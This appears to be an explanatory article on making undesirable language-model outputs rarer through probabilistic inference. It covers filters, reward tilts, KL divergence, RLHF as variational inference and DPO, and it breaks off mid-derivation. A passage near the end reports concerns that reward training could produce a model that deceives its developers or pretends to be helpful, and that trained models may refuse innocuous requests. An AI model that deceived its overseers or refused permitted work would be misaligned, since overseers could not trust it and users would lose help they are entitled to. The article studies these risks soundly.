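# Reducing undesirable outputs in language models by probabilistic inference

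## Language models, reward training and undesirable outputs

A language model is a statistical model that assigns a probability to every text it could produce. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models. Most of their replies are harmless, but some contain insults, private data, invented facts or instructions for causing harm, and developers try to make such replies rarer without making the others worse. They usually train the model to earn a high average reward, where the reward is a score that represents human approval. Another approach uses probabilistic inference, which involves updating probabilities on evidence and drawing samples from the result. The developer specifies a target probability for each output, usually the original model's probability updated on the evidence that the output is acceptable, and then approximates these targets by training or sampling.

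### From tokens to whole texts

A language model works with tokens, short pieces of text that are each roughly three quarters of an English word (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025, *How People Use ChatGPT*). Given a prompt, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the program draws an end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit.

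Since each draw depends on everything before it, the probability of a complete output is the product of its token probabilities. For a prompt x and an output y with tokens y₁ to y_T:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Suppose the prompt is "The soup was". The model gives "very" a probability of 0.2 as the next token, and after "The soup was very" it gives "salty" a probability of 0.05. The output "very salty" then has probability 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. Long outputs have very small probabilities even when they are ordinary. An output of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

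Researchers are usually interested in the total probability of all bad outputs rather than the probability of a particular one, but the total soon becomes impossible to compute exactly as outputs get longer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion outputs of two tokens and about 10⁹⁴ outputs of twenty. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) calculated the total exactly for DistilGPT2, a small model, but only for one prompt and two-token outputs, and this still took about 50,000 evaluations. For longer outputs, researchers have to estimate the total from samples.

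### What counts as undesirable

A language model first acquires its probabilities in pre-training, by learning to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This objective favours imitating whatever the text contains. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), lists offensive language, leaks of personal information, falsehoods and social bias among the consequences. These descriptions are too loose for an automated method, which needs a test that can run on millions of texts without a human reader. In practice, an undesirable output is a text that a stated rule, classifier or reward threshold marks as unacceptable.

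The simplest rule is a word list. In their two-token experiment, Zhao and colleagues counted an output as bad if it contained any token from a hand-picked list, mostly swear words. Checking a list is exact and takes little compute, but it misses insults made of ordinary words. A classifier, a second model trained to label texts, can consider context. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a classifier that grades replies to harmful requests on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and they counted replies graded 0.75 or higher as harmful.

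A reward threshold needs a reward model, which takes a prompt and a complete output and returns a single number, the reward r(x, y). To build one, developers show human annotators two replies to the same conversation and ask which is better. They then train the reward model so that the gap between the two rewards predicts the choice:

P(annotator prefers y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

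A gap of 0 means an even chance and a gap of 2 means about 88%. The formula uses only gaps, so a reward of zero has no fixed meaning, and someone has to read texts to decide which rewards count as bad. Zhao and colleagues did this for two reward models. They set the threshold at −5 for one, where most rewards lay between −5 and 5, and at −7 for the other, where rewards usually ran from about −10 to 10. Both thresholds are cautious. Most texts below them were egregiously bad, but some bad texts scored above them and went uncounted. Higher thresholds would also have counted nonsense and irrelevant replies, which tend to score low too.

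### One failure in a million

After pre-training, developers train models further to give good replies, a stage known as post-training. This makes bad outputs rare but does not eliminate them. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the effect as pushing bad outputs towards the tail of the distribution, where testers rarely find them but the public still encounters them.

Even rare undesirable outputs matter because so many people use language models. Chatterji and colleagues counted 2,627 million messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in late June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. If one reply in a million were bad, that traffic would produce about 2,600 bad replies a day. The traffic has probably grown since then. OpenAI claimed more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*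 (2026).

Tests before release are far smaller. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the typical test set at hundreds to thousands of queries. If query i leads to a bad output with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one bad output among n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If every pᵢ is one in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure, so a clean result is very weak evidence against failures at this rate. With a million queries, the chance rises to about 63% and the expected number of failures is one.

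Angell and colleagues tested five openly available chat models for rare failures, using 313 harmful requests worded plainly and without tricks. When they took one reply per request, choosing the most probable token at each step, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

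With so many draws, the classifier's mistakes could inflate these rates. A classifier that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 would mark about 63% of the requests through false alarms alone. But the same classifier graded all five models, and Olmo's low figure suggests that false alarms were rarer than that. If they were spread evenly across requests, they could not have exceeded roughly one in 50,000 of Olmo's replies. Much of Llama's 74% is therefore probably real, unless the classifier was markedly worse at judging Llama's replies. All the requests were harmful, so these rates don't apply to everyday traffic.

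### Reward training and the outputs it seldom meets

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the dominant form of reward training, uses the reward model to change the language model. The training program samples outputs from the current model, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters θ so that high-scoring outputs become more probable and low-scoring ones less. One of the simplest algorithms for this is REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. It follows the gradient of the average reward, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises that average fastest:

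∇θ E[r(x, y)] = E[(r(x, y) − b) ∇θ log pθ(y | x)]

Here E is the average over outputs y sampled from the trained model pθ. The term ∇θ log pθ(y | x) is the direction that makes the output y more probable. The number in front of it sets the step's size and sign, so the output's probability rises if the reward is above b and falls if it is below.

The baseline b is usually an estimate of the average reward for the prompt. Subtracting it reduces the noise from using only a few samples. It leaves the average gradient unchanged because probabilities sum to one, so a constant added to every reward cancels out. A common choice of baseline for each sample is the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt. If four outputs score 3, 1, 2 and −6, the output at −6 has a baseline of 2 and a weight of −6 − 2 = −8, while the output at 3 has a baseline of −1 and a weight of 3 − (−1) = 4. Trainers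 usually also subtract a penalty for distance from the original model, which keeps the model from producing only a handful of high-scoring texts.

All of this depends on the bad output appearing in the sample. Had the fourth draw been another harmless reply, the calculation would not have involved the text that scores −6. Zhao and colleagues point out that training lowers an output's probability directly only when the program samples that output. Otherwise the probability can fall only indirectly, either because other outputs become more probable and all the probabilities must sum to one, or because the model generalises from similar texts that were sampled. As training succeeds, bad outputs appear less often, so there are fewer direct corrections. If a training run draws one output for each of 20,000 prompts, a one-in-a-million failure would appear about once in fifty passes through the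 prompts.

Larger samples are of limited help because the objective gives rare failures little weight. If a model's ordinary replies earn an average reward of 3 and one reply in a million is a failure that earns −7, eliminating the failure would raise the average reward by only 0.00001. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same criticism of training on average loss in general. Developers can make the penalty for low rewards steeper, but Zhao and colleagues note that such changes usually reduce average performance. Their method, RePULSe, instead deliberately samples low-reward outputs and directly lowers their probability.

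### Updating a distribution on evidence

Reward training begins with a number to maximise. Probabilistic inference begins with a distribution, and Bayes' rule is the standard way of getting one. The rule starts from a prior, the probabilities before the evidence comes in, and produces a posterior, the probabilities afterwards:

P(y | acceptable) = P(y) × P(acceptable | y) / P(acceptable)

Suppose a model can give only two replies to some prompt. It gives reply A with probability 0.8 and reply B with probability 0.2, and a reviewer would accept A nine times in ten and B one time in ten. Then:

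- Reply A: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and 0.72 / 0.74 ≈ 0.97
- Reply B: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 0.03

The divisor 0.74 is the sum of the two products. This normalising constant makes the new probabilities sum to one, and here it is also the overall chance that a reply is acceptable. Reply B is now much less likely but still possible, because the reviewer sometimes accepts it. If the reviewer never did, its posterior probability would be zero. Korbak applies this scheme to language models, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. With 10⁹⁴ possible outputs rather than two, nobody can compute the normalising constant by adding up terms, and the posterior is easy to write down but hard to sample from.

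### Two directions of KL divergence

Any practical method therefore ends up with an approximation, and it needs a measure of how far the approximation is from the target. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions p and q it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

where the sum runs over all outputs. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It also changes when p and q swap places, since the distribution named first decides which outputs count most in the average. Reverse KL, or KL(model‖target), averages over the model's outputs. Forward KL, or KL(target‖model), averages over the target's.

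The difference can reverse a verdict. Take a target that puts nearly all its probability on two kinds of output, A and B, and very little on a third kind, C. One model produces almost nothing but A. Another covers both A and B but spends a third of its probability on C. With natural logarithms the divergences are:

| | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
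| Narrow model | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Broad model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

The broad model is much better than the narrow model by forward KL, but worse by reverse KL. Reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs, and the narrow model almost never produces B, so B has little weight in its average. Forward KL averages over the target's outputs, half of which are B. If the narrow model's probability of B fell towards zero and its probability of A rose by the same amount, its forward KL would grow without limit, while its reverse KL would approach about 0.68.

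The choice between forward and reverse KL depends on how much it matters if the trained model misses some of the target's outputs. A chatbot that gives only one kind of good answer may still be a good chatbot, but a search that finds only one kind of bad output leaves the other kinds in place, so Zhao and colleagues chose forward KL to train the model that does their searching. However, forward KL averages over samples from the target, which are unavailable at the start. Reverse KL requires samples from the model itself, which take only time to generate.

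Korbak separates the work into modelling, which means deciding what distribution the outputs should follow, and inference, which means getting samples from it. He takes both terms from probabilistic programming. A developer can settle on a target distribution and then try several ways of reaching it. A disappointing result may come from a badly chosen target or from a poor approximation to a good one. The choice of target also depends on the purpose, since a model that serves the public needs one that favours acceptable texts, while a search meant to expose failures needs one that favours texts the model should never produce.

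## The target: the original model updated on acceptable output

A target distribution starts from the original model, p0, and multiplies the probability of each complete output by a non-negative weight called the potential, φ. Dividing by the sum of the products turns them back into probabilities:

target(y | x) = p0(y | x) × φ(x, y) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ p0(y | x) φ(x, y)

The sum runs over all possible outputs y, so each prompt x has its own target and normalising constant Z(x), as Zhao and colleagues point out. The formulas below omit x to save space. If the potential is the probability that a reviewer would accept the output, the formula is Bayes' rule. Three potentials are common: a pass-or-fail test, an exponential of the reward, and a weight that fixes how often some feature appears across all outputs.

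### Filtering out the bad outputs

The pass-or-fail potential, b, is 1 for an acceptable output and 0 for an undesirable one. The target p0·b/Z, often called the filter, gives every undesirable output a probability of zero and divides the probability of each acceptable output by Z. The normalising constant Z is the probability that the original model produces an acceptable output.

Suppose a prompt has only four possible outputs, A, B, C and D, which the original model produces with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.01. Only D is undesirable, so Z = 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.19 = 0.99. Under the filter, D has probability 0, and dividing the original probabilities of A, B and C by 0.99 gives 0.505, 0.303 and 0.192.

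*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) applies the filter to a chatbot that must never curse, but it swaps the two values of b, assigning 1 to a text that contains a curse. Korbak's thesis repeats the mistake. With the printed values, the filter in the example would produce D every time. Both texts then state that curses have probability zero under the target, so the intended meaning is clear. A developer looking for failures, however, would want to sample from the distribution that the reversed filter gives.

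The filter divides the probability of every acceptable output by the same Z, so their relative odds don't change. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet et al., 2024) illustrates this with two sentences, one saying that potatoes were first cultivated in South America and the other in Africa. If the original model finds the first sentence 100 times more likely and both pass the test, the first is still 100 times more likely under the filter. The filter also preserves the original model's mistakes, because a falsehood that passes the test keeps its odds relative to other acceptable outputs.

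### The closest distribution without bad outputs

Many distributions avoid D. One is a model that always answers A. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, its average reward is 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the filter and every other mixture of acceptable outputs also score 1, so average reward can't be used to choose among them. Of these distributions, the filter is the one that changes the original model least.

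Kim and colleagues give a short proof. Let g be the filter and p any distribution that never produces a bad output. For acceptable outputs, p0(y) = Z g(y), so

log(p(y) / p0(y)) = log(p(y) / g(y)) − log Z

Averaging both sides over outputs from p gives

KL(p‖p0) = KL(p‖g) − log Z

The term −log Z is the same for every p. KL(p‖g) is zero if p is the filter and positive otherwise. Of all distributions without bad outputs, the filter is therefore the single closest to p0, and its KL divergence from p0 is −log Z.

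In the example this distance is −log 0.99 ≈ 0.01005. Moving all of D's probability to A and leaving B and C unchanged gives a slightly larger distance of 0.01010. Always answering A gives 0.693. The order of the two distributions matters. Because p0 sometimes produces D, KL(p0‖p) is infinite for every p that never does, so it could not rank the candidates.

The formula also shows how much the model must change to stop producing bad outputs. The distance is about 0.000001 if the original model fails once in a million outputs, and about 0.69 if it fails half the time. Removing a rare failure therefore requires almost no change to the model's other behaviour. If a model becomes noticeably duller or less helpful when a one-in-a-million failure is removed, the cause is a different target or a poor approximation.

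The distance can be much larger when acceptable outputs are rare. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses the filter to train models that prove theorems, replacing the test for harm with a program that checks each proof. If the original model proves a theorem once in 1,000 attempts, the distance for that theorem is 6.9.

### Tilting towards higher rewards

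A pass-or-fail test ignores differences among acceptable outputs. The exponential tilt accounts for them with the potential exp(r/τ), where r is the reward and the KL coefficient τ sets how strongly the reward counts. Suppose A and B have a reward of 1, C has 0 and D has −4. With τ = 1, the products of probability and potential are 1.359, 0.815, 0.190 and 0.00018. Their sum is Z = 2.365, and dividing each product by Z gives the tilt. The last row of the table gives each distribution's distance from the original model, KL(·‖p0).

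| Output | Reward | Original model | Filter | Tilt, τ = 1 | Tilt, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 | 0.505 | 0.575 | 0.606 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.303 | 0.345 | 0.363 |
| C | 0 | 0.19 | 0.192 | 0.080 | 0.031 |
| D | −4 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.00008 | 0.0000005 |
| Distance | | 0 | 0.010 | 0.059 | 0.129 |

The probability of D falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 12,900 with τ = 1, and to about 1 in 1.8 million with τ = 0.5. It never reaches zero, because an exponential is always positive. The tilt also moves further from the original model than the filter does, mainly because of C. C is acceptable, but its reward is lower than that of A and B, so it loses more than half its probability with τ = 1. A and B have equal rewards, so their odds stay at 5 to 3.

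The exponential form is the solution to a trade-off. A developer who wants a high average reward but also wants to stay near the original model can look for the distribution q that maximises the average reward minus τ·KL(q‖p0). At the best q, no small shift of probability from one output to another improves the total, so the marginal gain must be equal for all outputs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this condition with a Lagrange multiplier:

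r(y) − τ (log(q(y) / p0(y)) + 1) = the same constant for every y

Solving for q gives log q(y) = log p0(y) + r(y)/τ + a constant, so q is the original model tilted by the reward. τ sets the penalty for distance from the original model, so the target stays near that model when τ is large and depends mostly on the reward when τ is small.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilt as a posterior by treating exp(r) as the probability that an output is acceptable. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the rewards must be zero or less. Subtracting a large enough constant from every reward ensures this without changing the tilt, because it multiplies all the potentials by the same factor, which cancels when they are divided by Z. Subtracting 1 from the rewards in the example gives 0, 0, −1 and −5. The tilt with τ = 1 is then the posterior for a reviewer who always accepts A and B, accepts C 37% of the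 time and accepts D 0.7% of the time. Halving τ squares these probabilities, as if two independent reviewers both had to accept the output.

For a reward model trained on comparisons, this reading is a convention, because the annotators chose the better of two replies and never judged whether either was acceptable. With τ = 1, the tilt can also be interpreted in terms of the comparisons, since it multiplies the original odds between two outputs by the odds that an annotator prefers the first. A reward gap of 1 between A and C corresponds to a preference of 73% to 27%, or odds of 2.72 to 1. The odds of A over C are 2.63 to 1 under the original model and 2.63 × 2.72 ≈ 7.15 to 1 after the tilt.

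If the reward is pass-or-fail, the tilt gives nearly the same distribution as the filter when τ is small. With a reward of 1 for A, B and C and 0 for D, the tilt preserves the odds among the three acceptable outputs. D's probability is about 1 in 270 for τ = 1 and 1 in 2.2 million for τ = 0.1. Dymetman proves that this tilt converges to the filter as τ approaches zero, although it gives bad outputs some probability for every positive τ. With the graded rewards in the table, C's probability also approaches zero as τ does, so the tilt converges to 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B instead of to the filter.

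For pass-or-fail rewards, Dymetman suggests choosing the share of acceptable outputs and calculating τ from it, since τ has little intuitive meaning. The odds of an acceptable output are 99 to 1 in the example. Raising them to 999,999 to 1 means multiplying them by about 10,100, so exp(1/τ) ≈ 10,100 and τ ≈ 0.108.

### Fixing a proportion across outputs

Some faults lie in a model's outputs as a whole. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) studied a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to write biographies. Only 7.4% of its biographies were about women. No individual biography of a man is undesirable, so this fault can't be described by a filter that accepts or rejects each output separately. Khalifa and colleagues instead required that half of all biographies be about women.

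The potential for this target gives biographies of women a weight of exp(λ) and all others a weight of 1. Under the original model, 7.4% of biographies are about women, so an even split requires a weight of 0.926 / 0.074 ≈ 12.5, or λ ≈ 2.53. After division by Z, each biography of a woman is 6.8 times as probable as before, and each of the others is a little over half as probable. Relative odds within each group stay the same. The weight depends on the original model, whereas a pass-or-fail test does not. If 30% of the biographies had been about women, a weight of 2.3 would have been enough.

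With several requirements, there is usually no such simple formula. Khalifa and colleagues describe each requirement by a feature, such as whether a text is about a scientist, and its desired average. They draw a large batch of texts from the original model and weight each text y by exp(Σ λᵢfᵢ(y)), where fᵢ is the i-th feature and λᵢ its coefficient. They then adjust the coefficients until the weighted averages of the features are close to the desired ones.

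The exponential form comes from a theorem in information geometry. If any distributions meet the requirements, exactly one of them is closest to p0 in KL(·‖p0). It equals p0 times an exponential of this kind, restricted to outputs that the requirements allow. The filter is the special case in which the average of b must be 1. The theorem also covers the tilt, with the reward as the feature. In the example, the tilt with τ = 1 has an average reward of 0.919, and no other distribution with that average is as close to the original model. All three targets therefore change the original model as little as their different requirements allow.

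### Working without the normalising constant

With four outputs, we can calculate Z in one line, but a real model has far too many outputs to sum over. We can compare two outputs without Z, because the ratio of their target probabilities is p0(y)φ(y) / (p0(y′)φ(y′)), which takes two evaluations of the model and two of the potential. But Khalifa and colleagues note that even knowing Z would not give us a way to draw samples from the target.

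The difficulty is that a language model writes one token at a time, while the potential applies to complete texts. Kim and colleagues discuss a filter that forbids a word such as "malaria". Blocking the word whenever the model is about to write it would also keep it out of every text, but the resulting distribution of texts would differ from the filter's. Suppose half of the original model's texts open with a remark about mosquitoes and 90% of those go on to mention malaria, while only 10% of the other texts do. The acceptable texts then make up 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50 of the total, and mosquito openings account for 0.05 / 0.50 = 10% of them. Blocking the word leaves mosquito openings at 50%, because it acts only after the opening is written.

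To write the opening with the right probability, the program would need the probability that each possible opening ends in an acceptable text. Computing this again requires a sum over all continuations, repeated at every token. Kim and colleagues construct a fast model that writes out hard logic problems with proposed solutions, and a fast test that checks the solutions. They prove that no fast token-by-token model can reproduce this filter exactly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This worst-case result makes a general shortcut unlikely, but it applies only to exact matches and doesn't rule out good approximations.

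Nobody can calculate Z exactly, but a developer can estimate it from samples. For the filter, Z is the share of the original model's outputs that pass the test, as Kruszewski and colleagues note, so the developer can generate some outputs and count how many pass. Redrawing until an output passes produces exact samples from the filter. This takes 1/Z attempts per sample on average, or about 1.01 in the example. If one output in a million fails the test, the reversed filter, which keeps only the bad outputs, would take about a million attempts per sample.

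The tilt's Z is the average of exp(r/τ) over the original model's outputs, and a small τ makes this average hard to estimate. With τ = 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies an output's weight by about 22,000. A few rare, high-scoring texts can then account for most of Z, and a sample that misses them gives far too low an estimate.

### Choosing the target and approximating it

If a trained model performs poorly because it approximates the target badly, it needs better training. If the target itself was badly chosen, the test for acceptable output needs to be rewritten instead.

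The biography experiment probably contains both kinds of error. Khalifa and colleagues wanted 50% of the biographies to be about women, but the trained model reached 36.7% according to their table, or 35.6% according to their text. Some of the shortfall may already have been in the target, because they stopped adjusting the coefficients once the squared error, summed over the features, fell below 0.01. This allows an error of up to ten percentage points in a single feature, so the share of biographies about women in the fitted target may have been only about 40%. Unless sampling noise distorted the fit, the rest of the gap arose when they trained a model to match that target.

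In another run, they set goals for four professions at once. Biographies of scientists were supposed to rise from 1.5% to 40% but reached only about 20%. The same stopping rule can explain at most ten of the missing points, so at least about half the shortfall must come from the approximation. The cause affects the remedy, because fitting the coefficients more exactly takes little compute, while training takes much more.

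Dymetman gives a small example in which a model almost always produces acceptable output but approximates the filter poorly. Three of five possible outputs are acceptable, and the filter gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One candidate model produces acceptable output 93% of the time and spreads its probability much as the filter does, so only 7% of its probability would have to move to match the filter exactly. Another produces acceptable output 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output, so 54% would have to move.

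If the target is the pass-or-fail tilt and distance is measured by reverse KL, the narrow model is closer to the target than the broad one for any τ below about 0.064. At that value, the target is already almost identical to the filter and gives the two bad outputs a combined probability of about one in six million. As τ shrinks, reverse KL penalises probability on bad outputs more and more heavily, while the penalty for neglecting good outputs stays limited. If training could reach the filter, the filter would have a lower reverse KL than both models. Otherwise, lowering τ favours the narrow model, even though the target hardly changes and remains diverse.

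Some combinations of target and approximation method don't work in practice, although Korbak and colleagues describe the two choices as independent, and the target can be defined without reference to the method. The softmax function gives every token a positive probability, so a standard language model gives every bad output some probability too, and its reverse KL from the filter is infinite however rare those outputs are. A developer therefore needs forward KL or another measure that stays finite to train towards the filter, or must accept a tilt with a small τ instead. Kruszewski and colleagues kept the filter as their target and varied only the measure of distance. Models trained with measures near reverse KL were more often right on a single attempt, while those trained with measures near forward KL solved more of the theorems when allowed many attempts.

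## When reward training is itself approximate inference

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward r and the penalty for distance from the original model p0 together determine a target distribution, the exponential tilt p0·exp(r/τ)/Z, though developers seldom write it down. Without the penalty, the best possible model would produce a much narrower range of outputs.

### Maximising reward alone

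A model's average reward is the average of its outputs' rewards, weighted by their probabilities. It can't exceed the highest reward of any output, and it reaches that maximum only if all lower-scoring outputs have probability zero. In the four-output example from the previous section, A and B have a reward of 1, C has 0 and D, the undesirable output, has −4. The original model's average is 0.50 + 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.76. Any model that answers only A or B reaches the maximum of 1, including one that always answers A. If A's reward were 1.001, always answering A would be the only optimum, even though B is almost as good.

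Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and trace it to the objective. Even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and A is the best reply, a model that maximises average reward will give only A. Better exploration doesn't help, since it only makes the best output easier to find. Earlier researchers saw signs of collapse in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation, where reward-trained models wrote less fluent and less varied text.

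Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to avoid collapse even when a user needs only one output, such as a translation. A full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and the single most probable output is often poor. Collapse and the filter both remove D, as the developer wanted, but the filter keeps A, B and C in their original proportions.

### How the penalty creates a target

With the penalty, training maximises the average reward minus τ·KL(pθ‖p0). A few lines of algebra turn this into a distance from the tilt. E is again the average over outputs y from the trained model:

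E[r(y)] − τ KL(pθ‖p0)

= E[r(y) − τ log(pθ(y) / p0(y))]

= −τ E[log(pθ(y) / p0(y)) − r(y)/τ]

= −τ E[log(pθ(y) / (p0(y) exp(r(y)/τ)))]

= −τ E[log(pθ(y) / (Z · target(y)))]

= −τ KL(pθ‖target) + τ log Z

The first step writes the divergence as an average, and the second factors out −τ. The third moves r/τ inside the logarithm as exp(r/τ). The fourth replaces p0·exp(r/τ) with Z times the target, which is equal to it by definition. Since Z is the same for every output, it comes out of the average as a constant.

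The term τ log Z depends on the original model, the reward and τ, but not on the parameters θ. Any change of θ that raises the penalised objective therefore lowers the reverse KL from the target. The highest possible value is τ log Z, and only the target itself reaches it. For τ = 1 in the four-output example, log Z = log 2.365 ≈ 0.86:

| Model | Average reward | KL from original | Objective | KL from target |
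|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Filter | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| A and B only, at 5 to 3 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Always A | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Target | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0 |

The last two columns add up to 0.86 in every row. Always answering A, which is optimal for reward alone, is now worse than leaving the model untouched.

In practice, the training program applies the penalty to each sampled output by replacing the reward with the return, r(y) − τ log(pθ(y) / p0(y)). Before training, pθ equals p0, so the returns equal the rewards. At the target, A's return is 1 − log(0.575 / 0.50) ≈ 0.86 and C's is 0 − log(0.080 / 0.19) ≈ 0.86. B and D also have this return. If the baseline is the average return, REINFORCE then gives every sample a weight of zero, so training no longer changes the model.

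Statisticians call this kind of approximation variational inference. When they can't sample from a posterior, they search a family of convenient distributions for the one closest to it. Here the family is every distribution the language model can represent with some setting of its parameters. If we subtract 1 from each reward, as before, the constant Z becomes 0.87, which is the probability that the imagined reviewer accepts an output of the original model. The penalised objective is a lower bound on log Z, known as the evidence lower bound.

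### What explains the recipe's success

Korbak and colleagues conclude that penalised reward training succeeds because it minimises a divergence, and that maximising reward is incidental. They observe that maximising reward alone produces degenerate models, but that methods which only minimise a divergence work well. For example, the method of Khalifa and colleagues minimises forward KL and gets results comparable to penalised reward training.

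However, a developer can also start with any target that covers the same outputs as p0 and define the reward as τ log(target(y) / p0(y)). Penalised training with this reward then has exactly that target, so matching a target by reverse KL is always equivalent to penalised reward training.

Korbak and colleagues argue that forward KL avoids this because it averages over the target's samples. But a program can average over the model's own samples if it weights each one by target(y) / pθ(y), which gives the REINFORCE gradient with this ratio as the reward. *MaD-RL* (2026) constructs rewards for forward KL, reverse KL and other divergences, for tasks where the target frequencies are known and the program can count how often the model gives each answer. These rewards depend on pθ, so they change as the model changes, whereas an ordinary reward is fixed. Korbak and colleagues could fairly say that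 this is no longer reward maximisation in the usual sense, though the disagreement would then be mostly about terminology.

Their first observation also compares two different targets. Dropping the penalty is the limit of the tilt as τ approaches zero, where only the highest-scoring outputs remain. A method that minimised divergence from that target would produce an equally narrow model. The degeneration is therefore evidence for the more modest part of their argument, that the target matters, but not that reward is incidental. Without any reward, the target would be the original model and D would stay at 1 in 100.

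The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the same equivalence but argues that the model keeps more of what it knew because of the direction of the divergence. In its account, reverse KL lets training move one group of outputs towards the target without disturbing others. The direction can matter only if the model falls short of the target, because a model that reaches it has zero divergence in both directions.

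### Models that stop short of the target

The identity between the two objectives holds throughout training, but the trained model equals the posterior only at the optimum. For example, a run with τ = 1 might never sample D and leave its probability at 0.01, while producing A, B and C in the same proportions as the target. Its objective would be 0.82, about 60% of the way from the original model's 0.76 to the maximum of 0.86, but D would still be about 130 times as probable as in the target.

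Rarer failures hardly affect the penalised objective, just as they hardly affect the average reward. If D had started with a probability of one in a million, leaving it there would lower the objective by only about 0.000004. A developer who sees the objective level off just below its maximum therefore can't conclude that the model matches the posterior on rare bad outputs.

We also learn little from the equivalence about the path that training takes. Korbak and colleagues mention that Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that the average reward grows during training roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(pθ‖p0), and they acknowledge that their account doesn't explain this. The tilt does give this relation in the special case where the rewards of the original model's outputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The tilt then raises the average reward by s²/τ, and its KL from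 the original model is s²/(2τ²), so the gain is s√(2·KL). But this compares finished targets for different values of τ, while Bai and colleagues measured models partway through training. Explaining their result would require showing that training passes close to these intermediate targets, which the equivalence doesn't imply.

Many runs also limit the distance by other means, such as stopping early. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) discuss experiments by Gao and colleagues that compared early stopping with an explicit penalty. At the same distance from the original model, training with the penalty produced a higher score from the reward model, but no more of the true reward that the score was meant to measure. Hubinger and colleagues take this as a hint that the form of the limit may matter little in practice, but they doubt that the mathematical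 result covers early stopping.

"Conditioning Predictive Models" considers what sort of system reward training produces. It treats a pre-trained model as a predictor of text, and a prompt as a condition on its predictions. Its "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that reward training also yields a predictor, one that predicts text on the condition that the text scores well. The alternative is an agent that pursues high reward and may deceive its developers to get it. The equivalence between reward training and inference can't settle which of the two results, because it concerns the probabilities of outputs and not how the model computes them. A conditioned predictor and an agent could give identical replies to every training prompt and very different replies to other prompts.

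Hubinger and colleagues judge the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and they describe two ways it could fail:

- A predictor of human text needs some machinery for predicting how people pursue goals. Training could repurpose this machinery to choose the model's own outputs.
- A prompt supplies its condition from outside, but a reward-trained model has to store the condition in its parameters. A complicated condition may be harder to store than a simple goal whose pursuit also earns high reward.

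They expect a KL penalty to help against the first, since it forces the model to remain capable of general prediction. They also point out evidence against the hypothesis: reward-trained models often lose diversity in ways that exact conditioning would not produce. For example, a model trained to avoid harm may refuse innocuous requests.

Even if the hypothesis is true, the developer may not know which condition the model has learned. High scores for helpfulness fit both "this is a helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people for the probability that an output has the desired property and using its logarithm as the reward. With τ = 1, the potential is then that probability, and the tilt is an ordinary Bayesian update. If this isn't possible, they recommend at least bounding the reward. For example, with rewards between −4 and 1 and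 τ = 1, the odds between two outputs can change by at most a factor of exp(5) ≈ 148.

### Reaching the same target from comparisons

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) aims at the same tilt without training a separate reward model or sampling from the language model during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take the formula for the tilt and solve it for the reward:

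r(x, y) = τ log(target(y | x) / p0(y | x)) + τ log Z(x)

Z(x) is as hard to compute as ever. But the formula for annotators' choices uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, and τ log Z(x) cancels in the gap. Putting the trained model in the target's place gives:

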